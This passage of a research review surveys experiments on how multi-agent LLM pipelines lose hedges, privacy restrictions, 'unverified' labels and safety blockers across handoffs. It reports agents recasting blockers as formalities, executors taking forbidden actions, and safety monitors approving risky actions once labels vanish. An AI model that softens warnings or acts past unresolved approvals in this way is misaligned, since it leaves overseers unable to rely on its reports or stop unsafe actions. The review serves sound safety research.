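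They also had people judge whether each version still conveyed the same information. These judges found a change in 45.5 per cent of GPT-3.5's versions and 9.5 per cent of GPT-4's. By both measures, the more capable model relayed the stories far better. But the similarity program flagged none of the GPT-4 versions that the judges said had changed, as one would expect from a score that compares whole texts. Both models also tended to make the stories longer, whereas people playing the game usually shorten them.

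In *The PIMMUR Principles*, a paper on experiments that use language models to simulate human societies, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the instructions explained part of this fidelity. One of their principles is that a prompt shouldn't steer the agents toward a result, and Liu and colleagues had told their agents to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Zhou and colleagues reran the game with GPT-3.5 under three instructions. One kept the original wording, one asked the agents only to relay the message, and one told them to be as inaccurate as possible. Each condition had 100 chains of 15 agents, with five chains for each of 20 starting texts.

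Both new instructions produced more distortion than the original. The neutral chains did not differ significantly from those told to be inaccurate (P = 0.079). Zhou and colleagues conclude that, by default, agents corrupt messages more than earlier work had assumed.

For GPT-3.5, then, the request for accuracy accounted for much of the fidelity. The comparison between the neutral agents and those told to be inaccurate is harder to interpret. Its P value of 0.079 is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so a larger experiment might well separate them. The texts were also scored by similarity, so if some agents told to be inaccurate only reversed a claim or changed a name, their chains would look closer to the neutral ones than they were.

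Zeng's results suggest that the wording of the instruction matters less as the model improves. With the weak relay, telling agents to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly raised exact-wording recall after six hops from 0.707 (free prose) to 0.815 (precise prose). With the strong relay, free prose already kept at least 99 per cent of the facts, so the instruction could add almost nothing. However, even Zeng's free-prose agents were told to rewrite the complete handoff, while Zhou and colleagues used a neutral instruction but tested only GPT-3.5 in this experiment. Neither experiment therefore shows how faithfully a capable model relays a message when nobody has asked it to keep everything, and many orchestrators receive their subagents' reports under that condition.

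### Why other chains collapsed

Zeng explains the conflict with earlier work by arguing that relaying text over several hops doesn't cause a collapse unless the relay is weak or the stages transform the content. This fits the main results that show a collapse. Mohamed and colleagues' translation chains met both conditions, since the models were small and each step translated the text into another language. In Ao and colleagues' pipeline, the first agent had to write an analysis instead of passing the question on.

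The explanation is still an inference from experiments that differ in many ways. Ao and colleagues measured whether the last agent answered correctly, while Zeng measured whether facts were present, so the percentages aren't comparable. Zeng also didn't test the explanation directly by having the strong relay transform the same briefs at each hop. The analysis task came closest, but the agents still rewrote the whole handoff afterwards.

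If Zeng is right, the reassuring result applies to a fairly narrow job. Agents told to forward a report in full can probably pass it through several hops with little loss. But a subagent that reads a long log and reports what matters transforms it, and so does an orchestrator that merges five reports into one. Both also usually have to be brief. Zeng set no length limit, so the agents never had to choose which of the twelve facts to leave out.

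### What happened to the prohibitions

The facts closest to a concern are the prohibitions and constraints, such as the ban on rolling back the schema, but Zeng doesn't report their recall separately. Every published figure is an average over the twelve facts, with the ban weighted the same as a port number.

For the strong relay, the averages still limit how many prohibitions could have been lost. Precise prose lost no facts, so every prohibition must have survived. JSON's recall of 0.998 means that it lost two or three of the 1,200 facts, so at most three prohibitions. Key-value lines lost about 32 facts. If each brief contained one prohibition and every lost fact was a prohibition, about a third of the briefs would have lost theirs, although nothing suggests that the losses fell that way.

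The averages don't show whether the weak relay passed on the bans. Even precise prose lost an average of about 2.2 of the twelve facts in each brief after six hops, so the bans could have survived in every brief or in none. Zeng has released the code, so someone could rerun the chains and count the bans separately.

A separate count might still miss prohibitions that had been weakened. The program that checked the grader's answers accepted yes and no as well as names and numbers, so some questions about prohibitions probably had yes-or-no answers. If "do not roll back the schema" became "rolling back the schema is discouraged", a grader asked whether rollback was allowed could still answer no, and the fact would count as recalled even though the ban had become advice.

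The bans in these briefs were also unusually easy to pass on. Each one was part of the assignment from the start, and in the JSON format it had its own labelled field. The warning about untested backups, by contrast, depends on a subagent discovering the problem partway through a job and deciding to report it.

### How far the result extends

Six hops is more than the default depth limits in Claude Code and OpenClaw allow, although compaction can add hops. Zeng's figures show no sign that a capable relay suddenly fails at some depth within those six hops.

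Message length is a more serious limitation. Zeng's strong relay wrote fewer than 200 tokens per message, while a subagent's report may cover hours of work. A model that can copy twelve facts from a paragraph may not manage two hundred from several pages. The briefs also came from templates that stated each fact plainly and included no filler, so the agents never had to work out which sentences mattered.

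The two relays also differ in maker, size, compression and the software that ran them, as Zeng acknowledges, so the experiment can't show which of these differences caused the gap. It also doesn't show how capable a model has to be before the loss becomes negligible. A developer choosing a mid-sized model to save money would learn only that the threshold lies somewhere between 1.5 billion parameters and DeepSeek-v4-flash.

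This is a single-author preprint, and the strong model both relayed the messages and graded them, so its grades could favour its own way of writing. The exact-wording check doesn't have this bias and also shows the weak relay's large losses, so grader bias can't explain the difference between the two relays. But Zeng never had the grader answer questions about the original briefs, so a little of the apparent encoding loss at the first hop may come from the grader misreading an unfamiliar format.

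## The case that caveats and warnings are lost before facts

Experiments that count different kinds of content separately suggest that hedges (words that mark a claim as uncertain), objections and limits on how a fact may be used tend to be lost first, while places, times and decisions tend to survive. Zeng's averages don't show which facts a relay loses first.

An average survival rate can hide much of the loss of caveats. Suppose a report has eighteen plain facts and two restrictions. Each fact has a 97 per cent chance of surviving a handoff, and each restriction has a 58 per cent chance. On average the reader gets 93 per cent of the items, but if losing one restriction doesn't affect the other, the chance that both arrive is only about one in three ($0.58^2 \approx 0.34$). These rates are only an illustration, though they are close to scores measured under a tight word limit in an experiment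 described below.

### A news article after a hundred hops

For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 items in it, including names, dates, sums of money, quotations and hedges. They ran it through 100 transmission chains of 100 hops each, always with Gemini 3.0 Flash and the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent."

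On average, 8.8 of the 26 items (34 per cent) survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 hops, after which the count settled at about nine. The message shrank from 195 words to about 50, but its embedding similarity to the original fell only to about 0.78, so that score alone would have made the loss look much milder.

The kinds of items lasted very differently:

| Kind of item | Share surviving 100 hops | Hops until half had gone |
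|---|---|---|
| Place name | 100% | more than 100 |
| Organisation name | 50% | more than 100 |
| Dates | 35% | between 7 and 57 |
| Vote count | 30% | between 7 and 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Claims, hedges | under 25% | 1 |

The last column matters more for real systems than the state of the message at hop 100, because few jobs involve more than a handful of hops. At least half of the hedges were already gone from the first agent's message.

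The article also contains something close to a concern. Councilman Robert Tran voted against the project, called the timeline unrealistic and said the budget was likely to increase. He pointed to an earlier parks project that had gone 40 per cent over budget. His objection consists mostly of a claim, a hedge, a quotation and a percentage, which are the kinds of items that survived least well. Ghafouri and Ferrara don't report how often the whole objection survived, but when they asked human readers of the final versions which councilman had dissented, only 1 per cent answered correctly.

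Certainty inflation is the proposed tendency for a hedge to disappear while the statement it qualified remains, so that "likely to increase" becomes a flat prediction. The survival figures are weak support for it, because claims disappeared as quickly as hedges did. In many chains, Tran's prediction may have disappeared entirely instead of becoming a certainty. The half-life for hedges is also based on only two phrases in one article.

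### Firm and tentative texts end up sounding alike

In the second study, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from one that called the link "speculative" to one that called it "mathematical fact". A scorer rated the certainty each text expressed from 0 (very hedged) to 10 (extremely assertive). The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2.

After 100 hops, all ten texts had an average score close to 4.4. The gap between the highest and lowest averages had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60. The four most tentative texts had become more assertive by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the five most assertive had become less so by 1.3 to 2.6 points. In Perez and colleagues' terms, 4.4 is a strong attractor. Texts that began assertive still ended slightly higher than those that began tentative (4.54 against 4.29), but a reader would hardly notice the difference.

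If warnings behave like these texts, "Do not run the migration" would drift toward moderate advice, and a tentative worry would become firmer. That might help someone notice the worry, but it would misstate how sure the first agent was. A reader at the end of the chain couldn't tell whether a warning had started as a firm instruction or a passing doubt.

The result may not apply to prohibitions or to short chains. The most assertive text says that questioning the power of sweeteners is "pure delusion", and an agent that tones this down may be correcting an exaggeration, using what it learned about sweeteners in training. None of the ten texts contained a prohibition, which isn't a claim about evidence and so wouldn't need this kind of correction. The scores also come from every tenth hop, so they don't show how much a text changes over the two or three hops of an ordinary job.

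### Views and arguments that drop out

The third study started from a balanced text on how organisations should handle personal data, which attributed three views to the people who hold them and said that every approach involves trade-offs. After 100 hops, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, and only 59 per cent of the texts still acknowledged a trade-off. The texts rarely took a side, but they no longer described a disagreement. A language model judge rated how far each text presented an analytical framework instead of viewpoints that people hold, and the average rose from 1.33 to 3.29 on a scale from 1 to 5.

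Ghafouri and Ferrara counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so some views they counted as lost may have survived in other words. The judge's ratings didn't depend on keywords, though, and they support the same conclusion. In the migration example, this change would turn "the reviewer objects to migrating before a test restore" into "a safe migration depends on backups, timing and staffing". The second version still mentions backups, but the reader can't tell that anyone objected.

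Each of the two texts in the fourth study contained two strong arguments and two weak ones. A strong argument is one that comes readily to mind and that people find persuasive. One text was about allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes, and the other was about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. After 100 hops, the messages contained 25 per cent of the key phrases from the strong arguments and 14 per cent of those from the weak ones. Arguments for and against each proposal survived about equally well.

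When each argument passed through the chain alone, strong and weak ones kept similar shares of their phrases. The environmental argument for apartments kept 34 per cent of its phrases alone and 14 per cent when it shared a text with the other three. The argument about the university's reputation fell from 38 to 15 per cent, while the free speech argument rose from 18 to 27. Across all eight arguments, sharing a text lowered retention by 15 percentage points for the weak ones and 3 for the strong ones, but with so few arguments, that difference could be chance ($p = 0.13$).

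This matters when an orchestrator merges several reports, because each subagent's concern then shares space with everything the others found. The missing restore test may well be a weak argument in this sense. A failed backup is obviously alarming, but a reader needs a moment to see why a test that nobody ran should delay a migration.

### The last agent before the human

The fifth study used social media posts about leaving a job and moving to a new city. Strong emotion faded most. On a seven-point intensity scale, the most emotional post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 and the next from 5.05 to 1.50, while a moderately emotional one fell only from 4.02 to 3.17.

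The emotion a post expressed was more durable, at least for anxiety and anger. After 100 hops, posts written to sound anxious still read as anxious in 96 per cent of chains, and angry posts still read as angry in 94 per cent. Ghafouri and Ferrara then added a final agent instructed to share the text with a human reader. After this one step, only 27 per cent of the anxious posts still read as anxious, and 55 per cent read as hopeful. Of the angry posts, 59 per cent still read as angry.

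The same final step hardly changed the news article, where the average number of surviving items went from 8.7 to 8.8. So the agent that wrote for a human kept the facts it had but often changed the mood. If this held in a work setting, an orchestrator might receive a worried report and give the user a cheerful one. However, a worried post about a new job invites encouragement, while a report of untested backups probably doesn't, and nobody in this study had a decision to make.

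### What human readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people online for each study. Some read an original text and others read a version that had gone through all 100 hops and the final rewrite. Readers of the original news article answered 81 per cent of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42 per cent for readers of the relayed version. For the sweetener texts, readers rated the relayed versions as more credible than the originals. On a seven-point scale, the rating was 4.42 rather than 3.78 for the tentative text and 4.31 rather than 3.42 for the assertive one.

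Ghafouri and Ferrara present these as two parts of one problem, in which a message conveys less but persuades more. The two results come from different texts, though, so no experiment shows people trusting a message more while learning less from it. People who read the relayed news article rated it as less sufficient than the original (2.86 against 3.49), which suggests they noticed that something was missing. Readers of the relayed text about the university speaker also agreed less that it presented both sides fairly (4.46 out of 7, against 6.46 for the original).

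The tentative sweetener text is the more troubling case. The original described the evidence as thin. Readers of the relayed version, who had no way of knowing that the original was much more tentative, believed the text more and rated its level of confidence as more appropriate (4.74, up from 3.72).

### An instruction that invites selection

These five studies are the most detailed evidence that loss is selective, but they used one model and told every agent to share "the important parts", which means leaving some things out. Zeng told every agent to rewrite the complete handoff, and the strong relay in that study lost almost nothing. The two designs also differ in model, text and scoring method, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from the instruction.

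It's unclear which instruction is more realistic. Developers want subagents to send back short summaries, which is closer to asking for "the important parts" than for a complete copy. But what counts as important depends on what the reader is going to do. Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents only had to pass the text on, and a councilman's doubts are a secondary detail in a short account of a library renovation. An agent told that its reader is about to run a migration has a much better reason to keep the warning about the missing restore test.

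The studies are therefore better evidence about background qualifications in a story than about concerns that a decision depends on. To study such concerns, an experimenter needs reports that someone will act on, with limits that the next agent has to obey.

### Working facts survive a word limit and restrictions don't

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 such scenarios in areas including scheduling, human resources and customer support. Each mixes facts the next agent needs with private information and phrases that restrict how that information is used. A typical restriction is "Only tell the coordinator I am unavailable", from someone who wants to keep an appointment with an immigration lawyer private.

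A language model judge compared each handoff with the source. It gave an item 1 if the handoff preserved it, 0.75 if it paraphrased it, 0.35 if it weakened it and 0 if it left it out. The judge agreed with human labels on 92 per cent of a sample of 100 items. Wang and colleagues tried several formats and word limits, the tightest being a single sentence of at most 25 words. These are the average scores:

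| Model | Restrictions, no word limit | Restrictions, 25 words | Working facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.976 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.939 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

Wang and colleagues report a headline fall from about 0.80 to 0.57, which roughly matches the result for DeepSeek's model. The other two models started higher and fell further. Under the tightest limit, the handoffs entirely left out between 25 and 39 per cent of the restrictions, depending on the model, but no working facts. A more capable model, which they don't name, did no better at this length, scoring 0.526 for restrictions and 0.983 for facts.

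Scores varied a lot by kind of caveat. With 25 words, bans such as "do not include this in the final note" scored 0.87 with GPT-5-mini and 0.68 with DeepSeek's model. Limits on who may be told something scored about 0.81 with both. Hedges such as "probably" or "not confirmed" scored 0.48 and 0.38, and notes about whose information it was, such as "Alex told me this privately", scored 0.29 and 0.08. There were only 14 hedges and 10 ownership notes, so the scores for those two kinds are rough. But they fit Ghafouri and Ferrara's finding that hedges are lost early, and outright bans seem to be among the caveats more likely to survive.

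The sources averaged only 29 words, and without a length limit, GPT-5-mini's handoffs were about three times as long as the text they were supposed to summarise. The experiment therefore compares a handoff that had room for everything with one that had to leave things out. It doesn't test the situation of a real subagent that reduces hours of work to a page.

Wang and colleagues partly address this with 493 scenarios from PrivacyLens, another group's dataset, using recorded agent actions as the source. Restrictions scored 0.47 in free prose and 0.28 in a shortened version, while working facts scored 0.99 and 0.95. The researchers derived the working facts from the user's instruction, which may have made them easier to keep. They describe the records as semi-synthetic, so the results aren't evidence from systems in use.

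It is unclear why the restrictions are lost first. One possible explanation is that models treat them as background commentary. Wang and colleagues tested this by relabelling the same phrases as instructions instead of context, which changed the scores by at most 0.07 in either direction. A stronger instruction about what to prioritise when shortening raised Qwen's score by about 0.13, but it didn't reliably help DeepSeek's model.

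### Vague wording fails even when it arrives

A restriction can also reach the next agent in a form too vague to act on. To separate this from loss in transit, Wang and colleagues wrote the handoffs themselves. Each one contained the private information and a restriction at one of five strengths, and they counted how often the next agent revealed the information to an audience that shouldn't have it. Each cell is out of 48 attempts:

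| Wording in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| "X is confidential" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "do not disclose X" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These counts cover exact phrases and known variants. A second detector that also caught paraphrases found more leaks but the same sharp drop after "use discretion".

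The polite suggestion worked nearly as well as the order. "Use discretion" doesn't mention disclosure, so the reader has to guess what to be careful about. This implies that a relay's instructions should prioritize keeping the forbidden action in the message over keeping a stern tone. A relay that turned "do not disclose the appointment" into "handle with care" would do almost as much harm as one that dropped the restriction.

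These restrictions were easy to obey because the next agent could finish its task without the private information. Blockers are harder to obey, and agents can fail to heed them even when they are still clearly visible.

### When a handoff did better than the full record

Wang and colleagues found that avoiding handoffs by giving one agent the whole source was not safer. An agent that read the original transcript, restrictions included, revealed private information in 20 of 48 cases with GPT-5-mini and 11 of 48 with DeepSeek's model. When the agent instead read a handoff that the researchers had written with an explicit restriction, the counts were 2 and 1.

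The researchers' handoff stated the restriction more clearly than the transcript did, so the comparison between one agent and two isn't fair. In a separate test where a model wrote the handoffs in free prose, 8 and 9 of 48 outputs leaked, still fewer than with the transcript, possibly because some handoffs left out the private information. The stronger unnamed model leaked once in 48 attempts when it read the raw transcript, so single agents may leak less as models become more capable.

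The result is still hard to explain as simple loss. It fits Tran and Kiela's point that a model may use a good summary better than the full record. A writer who turns a passing remark into a clear rule can help the reader even while shortening the text.

Wang and colleagues took this further by attaching to each fact a list of the audiences allowed to see it. With lists drawn from the researchers' own annotations, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek's model leaked nothing in 48 attempts, and Qwen leaked 4 times in a related test. When the researchers introduced errors into 30 per cent of the labels, GPT-5-mini leaked 11 times and DeepSeek's model 15 times. Reversing the meaning of the lists brought leaks back to roughly the level with no restriction. The protection therefore depends on how accurate the lists are, and agents seldom add restrictions unprompted. Of 40 handoffs whose instructions didn't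 mention privacy, only 3 included any language restricting the private fact.

They also extended some chains to three hops. When each agent received the whole previous message, restrictions declined only modestly between the first handoff and the third, and the decline could have been chance. This resembles Zeng's result, where a message that survived its first writing changed little afterwards. When each agent recalled only part of the previous message from memory, the score fell by 0.38 with GPT-5-mini and 0.28 with DeepSeek's model. The number of leaks didn't rise steadily with the hops, because later agents sometimes dropped the private fact along with its restriction, which looks like an improvement if an experimenter counts only leaks.

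### Claims that lose the word "unverified"

Some caveats limit how far a reader should believe a claim. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studies one that is important for safety. Its test messages attach the label "(UNVERIFIED)" to a planning agent's claim that an action is authorised. An ordinary summary can keep "this action is authorised" but drop the label, which makes the claim read as settled fact.

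Hu audited 60 summaries and 250 notes that models had written for an agent's memory, with no one trying to deceive anyone. Two strong models classified each output without knowing which component had produced it. The summaries lost the unverified status in 10 to 13 per cent of cases, or about 17 per cent counting those that only weakened it. The memory notes lost it far more often:

| Model writing the memory note | Status lost | Label itself deleted |
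|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 100% |

The columns differ because many notes dropped the label but still indicated in other words that nobody had checked the claim. Some outputs instead kept the caveat but detached it from the claim. In one, the claim that the action "is authorized and within policy" was followed by a separate sentence, "Verification not available." A word search would count that caveat as preserved, but a hurried reader could easily miss that it undermines the claim.

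The kind of writing task seems to have mattered as much as the model. Llama-3.1-8B lost the status in nine of ten memory notes, but when Hu used it as a summariser in another test, wording about the status survived in 98 per cent of cases. The second figure is based on wording rather than meaning, so part of the difference comes from the scoring. Still, a model that keeps a caveat in one kind of message may drop it in another. Rules can similarly disappear when software compacts an agent's history.

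Without the label, most of the models that Hu used as safety monitors became more willing to approve risky actions. The models that wrote the summaries and notes all had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and Hu's audit covered a single hop. Larger models may well keep the label more often. But a system that uses a cheap model for memory notes and an expensive one for decisions would have the weakness that Hu measured, because the expensive model reads only what the cheap one wrote.

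### Doubt that never reaches the message

In all these experiments the caveat is written in the source, but Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that agents never put much of their uncertainty into words. An agent may be close to evenly split between two tools, two readings of a log or two search queries before it picks one. The next agent receives only the choice, in a message that can be exactly the same as if the decision had been easy.

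By their account, the problem then gets worse because the choice looks dependable. A complete command looks ready to run, and a filled-in field looks as if someone has checked it. Later agents build on the choice, so an early guess can end up supporting a confident conclusion. In the migration example, suppose a subagent finds two log entries, one suggesting that a restore test ran and one suggesting that it never did. If the "restore tested" field in its report accepts only yes or no, the subagent has to pick one, and if it picks "yes", the orchestrator will see only that.

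Shi and colleagues think a confidence score is not enough. An orchestrator that received a score of 60 per cent would know to be cautious, but not whether to reread the logs, ask the database owner or rerun the test. They propose sending part of the model's internal numerical state with the message, since that state may contain traces of the rejected alternatives. In their experiments, giving the next agent a signal of the first agent's uncertainty reduced the next agent's overconfidence with every model they tested. They also trained simple classifiers to estimate a small model's uncertainty from its internal state, with good accuracy.

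Shi and colleagues' argument is strongest for handoffs with a rigid format, such as a command or a form. An agent that reports in prose can express its doubt by writing, for example, "one log entry suggests a restore test and another contradicts it", so the orchestrator knows that the answer is uncertain and what to check. Shi and colleagues fairly object that verbal explanations depend on phrasing and may not reflect the model's actual uncertainty. But passing internal states requires models that can read each other's states, and a human at the end of the chain can't read them at all. The researchers acknowledge that their approach has drawbacks in interpretability and compatibility.

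Later agents also have to pass on a sentence that expresses doubt, and the results above suggest that it's among the first things they drop. An internal signal would avoid this loss only if each later agent passed it on too, and testing that would require a further experiment with more than one handoff.

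## Warnings that are repeated but no longer stop an action

Suppose the agent about to run the migration reads this message: "The restore test is still outstanding, but that's a formality the team can complete afterwards." A count of surviving facts would include the outstanding test, and a similarity score would probably stay high. But the message implies that the agent can migrate before the test is done, which the original report prohibited.

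Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* that this kind of loss needs its own measure. They distinguish semantic availability, meaning that a reader can still find the information in the message, from operational preservation, meaning that the information still restricts what the reader may do. Zeng's recall scores and Ghafouri and Ferrara's item counts mostly measure availability.

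In one task, an agent has to send a redacted summary to a vendor before a deadline, and company policy requires a security review first. The reviewer reports that the approval is missing, labels this a blocker and suggests requesting approval. The handoff still mentions the approval but describes it as "a formality" that "should not block the deadline". The executor acknowledges that the approval is still missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

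### A reviewer, a writer and an executor

Sun and colleagues wrote tasks about restricted documents, customer data exports, sharing with outsiders, policy exceptions, audit log changes and the scope of approvals. For each task, they fixed the goal, the blocker, the person who could lift it, the forbidden actions and a safe alternative before any model wrote anything. The blocker stays unresolved throughout, so dropping it is always an error.

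Each run, or episode, has three stages. A reviewer with the full record identifies the blocker. In a separate call, a generator writes the handoff, which contains text, a recommended action and status fields. An executor then chooses from a list of actions. It can read the handoff, the goal and notes about pressures such as a deadline, but not the full policy or the record of approvals. The reviewer found the blocker in all 1,296 episodes of the main experiment, so no later failure can be explained by the reviewer missing it.

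The executor had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative, to take a safe alternative if the handoff contained an explicit blocker or a duty to check approval, and not to stop for a mere caveat. An executor that went ahead after reading a caveat was therefore following its instructions. This makes the experiment a sensitive test of whether a warning's wording stayed strong enough to stop an action, but executors with more cautious instructions would have taken fewer forbidden actions.

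### Scoring the message separately from the action

Sun and colleagues count a handoff as preserving the blocker if it marks the blocker as active, keeps the safe alternative and doesn't recast the blocker as a caveat or something to check later. It must also score at least 0.75 for how clearly the reader could act on it and, in the simpler conditions, keep the unmet condition. If a handoff fails this test and shows signs of weakening or omission, they count the blocker as deactivated. Only two of the 1,296 handoffs fell into neither category.

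They also check whether a reader could recover all four parts of the concern (the stop, the unmet condition, the person who can lift the stop, and the safe alternative). They score the executor's choice separately, based only on whether the original policy forbade the action.

Some of the judgments about the message come from status fields that the generator itself filled in. To test whether this biased the results, Sun and colleagues had five other models judge 240 handoffs without telling them which condition had produced each one. The majority found the blocker inactive in 1.6 per cent of the handoffs from conditions designed to preserve it, and in 90.5 per cent of the rest. The majority agreed with the original scoring 93 per cent of the time on whether the reader could still act on the blocker, but only 65 per cent of the time on whether the handoff still identified the person responsible,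 so the figures for the person responsible are less reliable.

### Results from 1,296 episodes

In 336 control episodes, the handoff carried the blocker forward directly. Every one of these handoffs preserved it, and no executor took a forbidden action. The other conditions changed how the generator wrote the handoff. These are six of the ten:

| How the generator treated the blocker | Episodes | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action |
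|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed it over several simulated hops | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Passed the unresolved approval to the next agent | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Wrote amid repeated remarks that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited an earlier case as a precedent | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compressed it but kept a fixed structure | 72 | 27.8% | 0.0% |

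These percentages describe what happens once a handoff takes a particular form, not how often agents would write such handoffs without prompting. In the second condition, for example, the generator passed the approval on because Sun and colleagues designed it that way.

The models also differed in how often they deactivated the blocker. Averaged over all conditions, including the controls, the rate was 16.2 per cent of episodes for the larger of two Qwen models, 22.7 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and 70.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini, however, never took a forbidden action.

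Sun and colleagues ran another 476 episodes with seven more configurations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which appears to be the strong relay that kept nearly every fact through Zeng's six hops, deactivated the blocker in 55.9 per cent of its episodes with extended reasoning and 60.3 per cent without. A model that copies a list of facts faithfully when asked to may still soften a prohibition when the handoff has another purpose.

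### Why the most damaged handoffs weren't the most dangerous

Multihop compression deactivated the blocker in nearly every handoff but led to about half as many forbidden actions as passing the approval on. If every forbidden action followed a deactivated blocker, about a third of the handoffs with a deactivated blocker led to a forbidden action under compression ($31.9/97.2 \approx 0.33$), compared with about four-fifths when the generator passed the approval on ($60.8/76.7 \approx 0.79$).

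In the migration example, compression might shorten the warning to "Migration planned for tonight. Restore test pending. Work can continue on a copy." The instruction to stop and the database owner's name are gone, but the message still includes something safe for the executor to do. If an agent instead leaves the approval for someone else to confirm, the message might become "Backups reviewed. Whoever runs the migration should confirm any remaining approvals." That sounds as if someone has already done the checking. The executor must now decide whether any approval is missing without seeing the record of approvals, and running the migration is the obvious next step.

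Sun and colleagues attribute the difference only to what a handoff expresses combined with how the executor responds to it. They didn't test the explanation above, but some of their figures fit it. The safe alternative survived in 46 per cent of the multihop handoffs. In a separate repair experiment, adding only the safe alternative to damaged handoffs reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2 to 10.9 per cent.

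The order of the two conditions may not hold everywhere. Sun and colleagues repeated a few conditions in AutoGen and LangGraph, two common agent frameworks, with eight episodes per condition in each. Compression led to forbidden actions in six of eight episodes with AutoGen and seven of eight with LangGraph, while passing the approval on led to them in six and five. These samples are tiny, but they don't reproduce the large gap in the main experiment. The safer conclusion is only that damage to a message poorly predicts what the reader will do. For instance, the compression that kept a fixed structure deactivated the blocker in more than a quarter of handoffs without causing a single forbidden action.

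### How many handoffs still mentioned the blocker

Deactivation includes both blockers that the handoff left out and blockers that it mentioned but played down. Only the second kind supports the claim that a warning can be passed on and still fail to stop an action. Sun and colleagues don't report the split, but their other figures give a minimum for the second kind. With repeated low-risk remarks, 76.4 per cent of handoffs deactivated the blocker, but only 37.5 per cent lost the unmet condition. At least 38.9 per cent therefore kept the condition and still deactivated the blocker. The same subtraction gives at least 25 per cent for fitting the blocker into a plan and at least 24 per cent for multihop compression.

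In these conditions, agents fairly often repeat a warning that no longer stops the action. But much of the damage was ordinary loss, especially under multihop compression, where 86.1 per cent of handoffs dropped the ban on the migration. A count that scored the ban as a separate item would have caught those cases. A count fails mainly when it checks whether the message still mentions backups or restore tests but not whether it still forbids the migration.

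### Restoring the missing parts

Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 damaged handoffs, only three of which preserved the blocker. They gave each handoff to two executors, for 128 runs per repair. Every repair started from the same handoffs, so chance differences in how the generator wrote them can't explain any difference between repairs.

| What changed | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden action |
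|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four parts restored | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the stop | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the unmet condition | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| All except the person responsible | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the safe alternative | 91.4% | 0.0% |

Another experiment restored one part of the warning at a time, with newly written handoffs for each repair. Without any repair, executors took a forbidden action in 81.2 per cent of 64 episodes. Adding only the instruction to stop reduced this to zero, while adding only the unmet condition reduced it to 73.4 per cent. In the migration example, adding "no one has tested restoring these backups" would hardly change what the executor does, but adding "do not run the migration" would be enough to stop it. Wang and colleagues similarly found that a restriction has to name the forbidden act. The result here is less surprising,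 though, because the executor was instructed to obey explicit blockers.

Besides adding sentences in their repairs, Sun and colleagues updated the status fields, and when they restored the safe alternative, they made it the recommended action. The repair that left out the stop still named the forbidden action. These experiments therefore show that a clear, complete record works, but they can't isolate the effect of any one sentence.

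They also knew exactly what was missing, because they had written the original record. In a real chain, whoever repairs a handoff would need the reviewer's report, and an agent with access to that report might as well pass it on. The repairs are best read as evidence that an agent should check the original source again just before it acts.

### A safe action with a damaged record

Sun and colleagues also changed what the executor saw or had to do without repairing the 64 handoffs, 95.3 per cent of which had a deactivated blocker. When they told the executor to check for visible authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 109 of the 128 runs (85.2 per cent) to two (1.6 per cent). A stricter instruction, a simulated permission lookup and an instruction to ask a human for approval each reduced them to zero.

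An experimenter who looks only at the final action can miss a problem in the handoff, and agents often reuse handoffs. Suppose the executor checks for approval, finds none and leaves the database alone. The note that calls the restore test a formality remains in the project's records. A planning agent that reads the note the next morning may schedule the migration again, and the next executor may not have been told to check for approval.

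Asking for authorisation is still a simple precaution, and it works even when the executor doesn't know what the handoff left out. Its drawbacks are unclear because every task contained an unresolved blocker, so an executor that always asked for approval would have scored perfectly. In ordinary work, the database owner may already have approved the migration, and an agent that asks again every time would interrupt the owner needlessly. Sun and colleagues suggest pairing their tasks with ones in which approval has actually been given, which would show whether agents can tell the difference.

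### No rate per hop

Five compression procedures, with 48 episodes each, look at first like a measurement of loss by distance:

| Procedure | Simulated hops | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker copied directly | none | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Light summary | 1 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Normal handoff | 2 | 100.0% | 54.2% |
| Compressed handoff | 3 | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Aggressive compression | 4 | 100.0% | 79.2% |

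The procedures differ in format and framing as well as in the number of hops. For example, the versions with three and four hops present delivery as something everyone has agreed on. Any of these differences could have caused the change, so the results don't establish a survival rate of 75 per cent for one hop and zero for two.

The handoffs were also simulated. A single model wrote every stage and the final message in one response, so it could see the reviewer's finding throughout, unlike the later agents in a real chain. It could also choose the ending before writing the middle. The experiment can't show whether a real chain would lose more or less than the simulated one.

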